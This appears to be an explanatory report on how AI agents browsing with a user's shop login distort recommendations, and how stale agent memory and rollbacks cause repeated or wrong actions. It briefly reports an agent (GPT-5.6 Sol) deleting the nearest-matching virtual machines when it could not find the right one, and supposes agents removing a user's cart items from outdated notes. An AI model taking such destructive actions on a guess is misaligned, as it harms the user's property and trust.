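The exploring agent in the invented shop opened 25 product pages to learn how the shop works. It may have picked a coffee machine, a tent and some baby clothes only because their pages had different buttons. The shop records which pages somebody opened but not why. Few users would ever check that record, but it affects which products the shop displays on the next visit and in what order.

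### How a click becomes a sign of interest

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for each user, such as the products on a shop's home page. It can use explicit feedback, which people give on purpose by liking a video or rating a product. But people rate only a small part of what they look at, so recommenders also rely on implicit feedback, meaning behaviour that suggests an interest. In a shop, a page view is a weak sign, because people open many pages they don't care about. A long stay on the page, or dwell time, usually counts for more. A search indicates what the visitor was looking for, and adding an item to the cart comes close to buying it. (This describes common practice, and the weights differ between companies.)

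An exploring agent produces all of these signals, even though they don't reflect anyone's preferences. Dwell time is especially misleading, because the page stays open while the model generates its next action. On a video site, a short clip could play to the end in that time.

When the agent uses the user's login, the shop stores these signals as the user's. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) points out that designers of recommenders have assumed for two decades that a human receives each recommendation and acts on it. *Behind the Prompt* (Dastidar, 2026) makes a similar argument about search engines, which model users on the assumption that behaviour reveals intent. That assumption fails when the behaviour comes from an agent following somebody's private instructions.

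Platforms sometimes detect automated browsing. Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* that TikTok banned five of their automated accounts towards the end of their study and 15 more afterwards. They suspect the cause was their proxy servers, some of which were not in the country the proxy service claimed. An agent working in the user's own browser wouldn't have that problem. A ban also wouldn't help a user who only wants the platform to ignore what the agent viewed.

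The effects may reach other customers too. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) warns that unidentified agents could pollute the data recommenders use to learn about everyone. Dastidar found some support for this on a social platform built for agents, where a click-prediction model became steadily less accurate as its training data included more lower-quality agents.

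### How much can 25 views weigh?

As an illustration, not any platform's formula, suppose the user viewed 2 products a day for the past 50 days and the agent views 25 today. The agent accounts for 25 of the 125 views, or 20%.

Many recommenders give recent behaviour more weight because interests change. If a view's weight halves every 7 days, a view that is *d* days old has a weight of 2^(−*d*/7). The user's 100 views, which are between 1 and 50 days old, then have a combined weight of about 19.1. The agent's 25 views are all from today, so their combined weight is 25. The agent's share of the total weight is 25 / (25 + 19.1), or about 57%.

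The table shows that share over the next four weeks. In the first two columns of percentages, the user goes back to viewing 2 products a day.

| Time since the session | Equal weights | Weight halves every 7 days | Weight halves, but the user stays away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same day | 20% | 57% | 57% |
| 1 week | 18% | 38% | 57% |
| 4 weeks | 14% | 7% | 57% |

When recommendations favour recent views, the agent's influence is larger at first but fades sooner. But if the user doesn't return to the shop, the agent's share stays at 57%, because the user's own views lose weight at the same rate as the agent's. Someone who shops there twice a year could still see the effects months later.

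Signals stronger than views, such as adding items to the cart, would raise the agent's share. If the shop counted each of the agent's 2 cart items as five views, and the user had put nothing in the cart, the agent's share on the first day would be about 65%.

The share of wrong recommendations can differ from the 57% share of the weight, because it also depends on how the 25 products are spread across categories. If they come from 25 unrelated categories, each category gets only about 2% of the total weight, while a user with two steady hobbies would have about 22% on each, so the hobbies would probably still dominate the home page. An agent that opened 25 coffee machines to compare their pages would change the home page much more.

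### How quickly do real feeds change?

Researchers study recommenders with sock-puppet accounts, in which a program acts as the user and the researchers record what the platform recommends. These audits provide unusually direct evidence for this topic because the browsing is automated and the platforms are real. But they mostly use new accounts, so they don't measure what happens to a profile that a person has built up over years. The audits described here tested video sites and search engines, not shops.

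*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026) audited the feed in TikTok's mobile app. For each topic, an account searched for videos and watched the first 25 results. It then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. For cooking, 89 of the 200 videos were on the topic, compared with 17 for an account that skipped everything. The counts were 76 compared with 3 for fitness, and 89 compared with 3 for sports betting.

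In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) ran 68 accounts and used the language model GPT-4.1 to judge which videos matched each account's interests. The accounts watched, liked and bookmarked at least 25 matching videos, then used the feed for about an hour a day. In accounts whose starting interests were cooking and a divisive topic, the share of matching videos soon rose to around 70%.

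An agent can change an account's recommendations without pressing "Like". In an audit from January and February 2025, Mosnar and colleagues found that watching videos influenced TikTok's recommendations most, whereas two earlier audits found that following a creator did. The comparison is uncertain. When Mosnar and colleagues requested the data TikTok held on their accounts, the viewing history was almost complete, but likes and follows were missing for most accounts, so TikTok may never have counted them.

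Feeds also vary for reasons unrelated to anyone's behaviour. In the same study, the feeds of two accounts that behaved identically were on average only 10% similar, measured by the hashtags on their videos. A user who finds tents on the home page therefore can't be sure that the agent's browsing caused them to appear.

### How well do they recover?

Kaplan and colleagues also tested ways to remove a topic from an account's recommendations. They copied one account's viewing history to new accounts by imitating the app's messages to TikTok, so that the copies differed only in what they did next. In a test with cooking videos, accounts that kept watching them found that 30.5% of their next 200 videos were about cooking. Skipping the cooking videos lowered this to 16%. Marking each one as "Not Interested" lowered it to 4.75%, which was not significantly different from an account with no viewing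 history. In 15 longer runs across the three topics, "Not Interested" worked better than skipping in ten and about equally well in the other five.

Some accounts then started watching the topic again. In 11 of the 15 runs, accounts that had skipped the topic before watching it again got significantly more of it than accounts that kept skipping. Kaplan and colleagues call this a relapse, which was less common after "Not Interested" but occurred for all three topics. The comparison doesn't show whether TikTok had kept a record of the old interest, because a new account that began watching cooking videos would also have received more of them. Either way, a user who had cleaned up a feed would have to do it again after another careless session.

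*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues, 2021) tested whether watching debunking videos reverses the effect of conspiracy videos on recommendations. Accounts watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it, in ten runs for each of five theories. On a scale from −1 (all debunking) to 1 (all promoting), the average score of the recommendations went from −0.07 at the start to 0.01 after the promoting videos and −0.27 after the debunking ones.

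The second set of videos pushed the recommendations past their starting point in the other direction. For conspiracy theories about the attacks of 11 September 2001, the recommendations ended closer to where they began, with the share of videos promoting them rising from 14% to 43% and then falling to 13%. Watching 40 videos to offset another 40 is a lot of work, and few people would view 25 pages about their own hobbies to correct a shop's home page.

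Recovery also depends on the topic. Pecher and colleagues gave some TikTok accounts an initial interest in one divisive topic and had them also watch any cooking videos that appeared. Cooking videos gradually crowded out those on vaccines, climate change and the flat-earth theory, even though the accounts kept watching them. They didn't crowd out US politics, which stayed at roughly 60–80% of the feed for most of the 15 days. TikTok may treat misinformation differently, or politics may have been more popular at the time. A shop's recommendations could show similar differences if it promotes some product categories more than others.

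Search results seem to change less. In the YouTube audit, the average score for search results went from −0.39 at the start to −0.42 after 40 videos promoting misinformation, which means the results contained slightly less misinformation. *Digital Gatekeeping* (2025), an audit of web search engines, found more of an effect. Its programs visited 20 websites and collected their cookies before searching for news about the Israel–Palestine conflict. This history made the results vary more, but the increase was significant only on Google. The programs weren't signed in, so an agent that shares the user's cookies may affect their search results even if it stays out of their account.

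### Deleting, pausing or pressing "Not interested"

YouTube users can influence their recommendations by removing individual videos and searches from their history, pausing the history, or clearing it, according to the YouTube help centre as quoted in Fortune (2022). TikTok offers "Not Interested", keyword filters and a command that refreshes the feed, but Kaplan and colleagues tested only "Not Interested".

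Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* tested YouTube's controls using data that 22,722 volunteers shared through a browser extension. The researchers followed them from December 2021 to June 2022, according to infoDOCKET's *YouTube’s ‘Dislike’ Button Doesn’t Do What You Think* (2022). Fortune reports a success rate of 43% for "Don't recommend channel", 12% for "Dislike" and 11% for "Not interested". The test also covered removing a video from the history, and none of the options effectively stopped unwanted recommendations, according to the Washington Examiner's *YouTube ‘dislike’ button rarely shifts recommendations, study finds*. YouTube replied that Mozilla had not considered how YouTube's systems work.

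Differences in persistence may explain much of the gap between the 11% and the near-complete recovery on TikTok, though the platforms and years also differ. Kaplan and colleagues had the button pressed after every cooking video that appeared, and they note that real users may not be so persistent.

The table compares the options for a user whose agent has explored, or is about to explore, a site. The last column is inference.

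| Control | When to use it | Evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing the history | Before the session | None of these audits tested it | Somebody has to remember to do it |
| Deleting the agent's entries | After the session | Limited success on YouTube (Mozilla) | The user has to know which entries are the agent's |
| "Not interested" | Whenever an unwanted item appears | Strong on TikTok with constant use (Kaplan and colleagues), weak on YouTube (Mozilla) | The agent's views stay in the history |
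| Clearing the whole history | After the session | No lasting effect found in a small YouTube check (Tomlein and colleagues) | The user's own history goes too |

The evidence that deleting all history works is weaker than it looks. Tomlein and colleagues watched five videos on each of a few topics, used Google's button for deleting all history, and found no remaining effect on the home page, recommendations or search results. But in their pilot runs, recommendations sometimes took 20 videos, and sometimes 30 or more, to change noticeably. Five videos may have been too few to have an effect that deletion could remove.

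Clearing the history also erases the user's own activity, as restoring an old snapshot of an account does. In the illustration, it would remove the user's 100 views along with the agent's 25, and the next few clicks would then determine nearly all of the recommendations. Deleting only the agent's entries is better if the user knows when the session began and ended. Pausing the history during the session is better still, provided the site offers it and its recommender ignores activity during the pause.

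In the passage that Fortune quotes, YouTube doesn't promise that deleting history also deletes interests its systems have already inferred from it. A recommender may store a summary of each user's tastes separately from the list of views, and the company may update that summary later or not at all. The passage also doesn't mention copies held by advertisers. Many shops load an advertising company's code on their product pages, and that company can record the visit itself. Deleting the entry at the shop wouldn't normally delete the advertiser's copy, so advertisements for tents could follow the user to other sites after the shop had stopped recommending them. (These are inferences from common practice.)

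### What a ranking does to a shopping agent

A person can ignore tents on the home page, but an agent choosing a product for the user may be more easily influenced by what the shop shows first.

For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shop that displayed eight products in two rows of four. They randomly changed the products' positions, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, then asked agents to choose a product for a typical person. Randomizing these features let the researchers measure how each one affected the agents' choices.

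They then fitted a statistical model that scores each product by adding contributions from its position, labels, price and other features. The chance of choosing a product is *e* to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. For Claude Sonnet 4, being in the top row adds 1.224 to the score, which makes a product about 3.4 times (*e*^1.224) as likely to be chosen as an identical one directly below it.

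The table's first column of percentages applies this to two identical products, one above the other, and gives the chance that an agent choosing between them picks the upper one. The other columns show how a label changes the chance that an agent picks a product it would otherwise pick 10% of the time.

| Agent's model | Takes the upper product | With "Overall Pick" label | With "Sponsored" label |
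|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | 24.3% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 19.9% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | 42.6% | 7.9% |

The agents discounted advertising but trusted the shop's own endorsement, "Overall Pick". Allouah and colleagues didn't test a label such as "Recommended for you". If agents trust that label as much, a later agent could rely on recommendations based on an earlier agent's random clicks.

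Telling the agents to ignore position didn't remove the effect, and neither did replacing the page with a plain text list. Clear requests helped more. When the user named a brand, colour or budget, the newest models in the study almost always chose a matching product. An errand such as "order the same coffee filters as last time" should therefore be fairly safe from a distorted ranking, but an open request such as "find me a good coffee machine" is more vulnerable.

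These models are more than a year old, and current ones are unlikely to have exactly the same preferences. Even within the study, an update to Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its preference from the bottom row to the top. Later work suggests that the general problem persists. *AgenticShop* (2026) reports that promotional content frequently distracted web agents and led them to give incorrect product information. According to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) found that agents' choices shifted substantially and predictably when researchers changed prices, ratings, product order or persuasive text.

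### Has anyone tested the whole chain?

The audits show that automated viewing changes recommendations on real video platforms, and the shopping experiments show that product order and labels change what agents choose in a mock shop. None of these studies measures how much 25 page views by an agent would change the order of products in a real shop, or whether one agent's browsing affects what another agent buys.

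The combined effect could be small even if agents respond strongly to position. Suppose exploration moves a certain coffee machine from the second row to the first in one of every ten accounts. An agent like Claude Sonnet 4 would then choose it about 27% of the time in those accounts, up from 10%, but only about 12% of the time on average across all accounts. (This ignores the product that moved down to make room.) But the effect could grow with use, because when an agent opens the products at the top of the list, the shop may be more likely to put them there next time.

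An agent could also be misled by reading the browsing history directly, even with no recommender involved. *PersonaTrail* (2026), a benchmark for personalised web agents, uses requests with phrases such as "my usual", which the agent must interpret by working out the user's preferences from past browsing. In the invented shop account, that browsing would include the 25 pages the first agent opened, so a later agent asked to buy "the kind I like" might conclude that the user goes camping.

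Researchers could extend the comparison of clean and explored accounts to test whether exploration changes search rankings and whether those changes affect purchases. They would first run the same searches in all the accounts and record the order of the results. If the order differed between clean and explored accounts, they could then reproduce both sets of rankings in a mock shop, with identical prices, ratings and labels, and ask new agents to choose what to buy.

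## What happens when the agent's memory no longer matches the account?

The user asked the first agent to learn the invented shop so it could run errands there later, which requires the agent to store what it learned. An exploratory session therefore changes both the account on the shop's server and the agent's memory, and restoring one doesn't restore the other. The memory consists of the notes, saved procedures and past runs that the agent rereads in later sessions.

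Suppose the agent's notes contain these entries:

- The "Save address" button submits the form immediately.
- The notification switch takes effect without a "Save" button.
- The cart holds two test items.
- The address book contains a test address, number 8841.

The entries about the button and the switch describe how the shop works and stay true until the shop changes its design, but those about the cart and the address describe the account at one moment and become false as soon as somebody cleans up the account. The table shows the four possible combinations, inferred from how accounts and agent memories work.

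| | The agent keeps its notes | The agent loses its notes |
|---|---|---|
| **Somebody restores the account** | The notes describe items that are gone | Nothing conflicts, but the agent has to learn the shop again |
| **Nobody restores the account** | The notes match the account until somebody changes it | The agent explores again and leaves the same residue twice |

### The account goes back, but the notes stay

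Suppose the user deletes the made-up address and empties the cart, then adds two presents. A later agent reads in its memory that the cart holds two test items, sees two items there, and removes the user's presents. If it also tries to delete address 8841 and can't find it, it might pick the nearest match instead, as GPT-5.6 Sol did with the virtual machines.

Some outdated notes are harmless. If the user has turned the notification back on, an agent that believes it is off will only check the order page unnecessarily. But the agent can't tell from a note alone whether the note is out of date. Ding and colleagues warn that an old memory can override a fresh observation because nothing marks the memory as expired.

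Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested how outdated records affect agents that use software tools. In simulated customer-support tasks, they added outdated records to the agents' memories at a rate of 30%. The success rate fell most, by 25 percentage points, for the memory design that combined a list of facts with a search through old sessions. This was the only statistically significant drop.

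In other tasks, a fact changed partway through, such as a customer's address. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 75–100% of these tasks, depending on the type of work, when its memory replaced the old value with the new one. It succeeded in only 35–70% when it searched old sessions, which could return both values. Replacing outdated notes therefore seems to work well, but somebody has to record the change in the agent's memory. A user who deletes an address in the shop probably won't think to edit the agent's notes as well.

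### The notes go, but the account stays

If the user clears the agent's memory, the made-up address stays in the account, but the agent no longer knows that it has explored the shop. Asked to learn the shop again, it would probably save a second address and another draft, and open another 25 product pages. The membership button could do more harm this time. If the shop allows only one trial per customer, the button that started a free trial in the first session might start a paid membership in the second. (These are inferences.)

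A rollback that restores only the agent has the same effect. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026; not the Zheng of *WebGuard*) tested this with simulated outside services. In all ten trials, an agent restored to a point just before an action it had already completed repeated the action. It never did so in ten trials without a restore. The services could recognise an exact repeat of a request, but the restored agent worded its request slightly differently, so they treated it as new.

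The same paper collects reports from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks about agents repeating actions, including sending emails twice and making repeated charges. These reports come from everyday use, but they don't show how often agents repeat actions.

An agent can't fully prevent this by making a note after each action. As *Safe to Resume?* (2026) points out, an outside service may complete a payment or send a message before the agent has stored the result. If the agent's program crashes in between, the action has no record. It would be safer to write "about to save a test address" before clicking, and to store that entry where a rollback can't erase it. After a crash, the agent would know to look in the address book before trying again. (This is an inference. Zheng and colleagues propose a similar log for actions that can't be undone, but they had not yet built it.)

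### Which notes should survive a rollback?

AgentRewind lets an agent carry a note from an abandoned attempt into the next one. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, go further by setting rules for what such notes may contain. Their system restores both the environment and the agent's record of its current attempt, but it keeps a separate memory with four parts:

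- the goal of the task,
- how the environment behaves,
- what earlier attempts achieved,
- why the latest attempt failed.

No part of the memory describes the current state, which the agent has to read from the restored environment. The instructions to the model that writes up a failed attempt include the rule "Never claim the present". In the shop, "this button submits the form" could stay as knowledge about the environment and "an earlier attempt put two items in the cart" could stay as history, but "the cart holds two items" would have to be removed.

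Another rule requires each record of a failure to include its conditions, because a bare "X does not work" would discourage the use of X anywhere in the next attempt. The system also accepts only actions that the agent carried out and whose results the agent observed. If an agent planned to delete the address but never did, it couldn't record the address as deleted.

Yu and colleagues tested the system on simulated household tasks, simulated science experiments and questions that require tools. With three models, it completed on average 47.0%, 69.4% and 76.5% of the tasks, between 3.0 and 6.6 percentage points more than the best alternative for each model. The table shows what happened on the science tasks with DeepSeek-V3 when they removed one half of the system.

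| Version | Tasks completed | Steps per task | Rollbacks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps lessons, no rollback | 70.5% | 36.5 | None |
| Rolls back, keeps no lessons | 69.4% | 46.7 | 1.30 |
| Does both | 76.8% | 42.4 | 0.92 |

An agent with neither half completed 67.9%, so each half added little without the other. The version without lessons also rolled back more often, perhaps because it kept repeating its mistakes. Each repeated attempt could leave something behind in a shop account.

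These comparisons support keeping lessons, but they don't separately test the rule about the present. Testing that rule would require a version that rolled back and kept all its notes, including the outdated ones.

The rule also depends on a complete rollback. In the test environments, restoring a checkpoint undid what the agent had done, so any claim about the abandoned state was suspect. If a rollback reset only the agent, the two items would still be in the shop's cart, and deleting the note about them would remove a true and useful fact. A dated history entry works in both cases, because "I put two items in the cart on Tuesday" stays true whatever happens later and gives the next agent a reason to check the cart.

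### Undoing the memory itself

Sometimes the user wants to undo changes to the agent's notes. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves a copy of an agent's entire memory every time the agent writes to it, along with a short description of what changed. The user can then ask in ordinary language to "go back to before you tried the address form", for example. The system searches the descriptions by keyword and by meaning, combines the two rankings, has another model reorder the best candidates, and restores the top-ranked copy.

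The system had difficulty finding the right version. On LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations, its first choice was correct for 20.5% of requests, compared with 12.0% without the final reordering. On a second benchmark, the paper's results table gives 33.4%, but its text gives 39.4%. A product built this way should therefore show the user a few candidate versions before restoring one, though even the top five on LoCoMo included the right version only 38.9% of the time. Restoring the wrong version could do harm, because the system discards the versions that follow it.

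Restoring an old version of a model's memory worked better than telling the model to ignore what it had learned since. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, answers to questions about the earlier state scored 36.1 out of 100 after a restore, compared with 19.3 when the model had the whole history and an instruction to disregard the later part. Telling an agent to "forget what you saw in the shop" may therefore not be enough if its notes are still there.

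Su and colleagues say their system doesn't try to undo side effects in outside services. If the shop account's user asked it to undo the exploratory session, the agent would lose its notes about address 8841, but the address would stay in the account. Before erasing such notes, the user should have the agent use them as a clean-up list. Restoring the whole memory to an earlier state also removes any useful lessons the agent has stored since then.

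### Agents repeat what they have stored

Stored runs can be a problem even when every fact in them is correct. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the agent tends to produce an output very similar to the stored one, which they call experience-following. This is useful if the stored run was good, but if the run contained an error, the agent may repeat the error and store it again.

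Researchers compared several rules for what to store in memory, using agents that query health records, plan a car's route or identify network attacks. All the agents started with a small set of examples.

| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
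| Runs that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, while strict selection gave the best results for all three agents. But strict selection requires a correct answer to compare with, and an exploratory session has none. An agent that learned the shop's layout and saved a made-up address along the way would probably pass as a success. If a later agent followed that run closely, it would save an address too. (None of the three agents operated software through a screen, so this is an inference.)

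Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an error can return after somebody deletes it from an agent's memory. Suppose an agent concludes from one session that it must save an address before it can see delivery prices. Later agents follow this rule, and the system stores their runs. If the user then deletes the rule, the next agent that looks for lessons in those runs will still find agents saving an address first, and may derive the same rule again. The researchers found associations between old and new rules that fit this account, but they don't claim to have shown that the old rules caused the new ones.

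They propose keeping the runs and their outcomes but discarding the advice derived from them after each task. Compared with storing the advice, this raised the success rate in WebShop, a simulated online shop, from 34.0% to 46.3% with one model and from 47.3% to 54.0% with another. Yu and colleagues' agents did better with stored lessons, but they reused those lessons in further attempts at the same task. In WebShop, the stored advice was applied to different tasks, where it was more likely to be out of place. For the shop account, this suggests that "this button submits the form" is safer to store than "always save an address first".

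Errors can also spread between agents. Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, planted errors and passed each agent's output to the next. The share of contaminated results rose from 40% at the first of four stages to 75% at the last. Because the errors were planted, these figures don't measure how often an agent's notes go wrong on their own.

### When is a note worth checking?

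An agent that discards its notes has to explore again, while one that trusts them may act on something that is no longer true. It can often avoid both problems by keeping its notes and checking the account before acting on them. For example, if it had noted that the cart held two test items, it would open the cart and compare the product names with those in its notes before removing anything. If they didn't match, it would leave the cart alone and correct the note.

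Checking a note takes time, so it isn't always worthwhile. Let *p* be the chance that the note is still true, *H* the harm from acting on it if it is false, and *k* the burden of checking. If the check always finds the truth, it is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*H* is greater than *k*. Suppose a check takes one minute and a wrong action takes the user 30 minutes to fix. The agent should then check unless it is at least about 97% sure of the note. A note about the search box's location rarely needs a check, because the agent will see at once if it is wrong.

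An outdated note can still be worth keeping. *PACMI* (2026) observes that old memories may no longer support current decisions but remain valid as historical records. For example, if the address book no longer contains number 8841, the agent should mark its note "gone when checked on 3 October" rather than delete it, so that it still knows not to repeat the experiment.

But an agent can check only what the shop shows. It can look for an address in the address book, but it may not be able to see which of the 25 page views still influence the recommendations. A trial may appear as "active" without showing whether it will renew. A saved "last 30 days" filter could also make a true note about an older order look false. And opening a product page to confirm a note adds another view.

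A change to one part of an account can make a note about another part false. In *STALE*, a benchmark of agents' memories, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that models struggle to recognise when one change should invalidate related memories. Suppose the agent noted that delivery is free, which was true only because of the trial membership. After the user cancels the trial, the membership page shows the cancellation but not its effect on delivery. An agent that checked only whether the trial was still active could update its note about the trial and still tell the user that delivery is free.

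Having the right value in memory isn't always enough either. In Mishra and Mishra's tasks with changed facts, the search through old sessions gave the agent the current value in 55 cases, but the agent acted on it in only 30. The search results often included the older value too. Mishra and Mishra didn't measure how often agents check a memory before acting, leaving that for future work.
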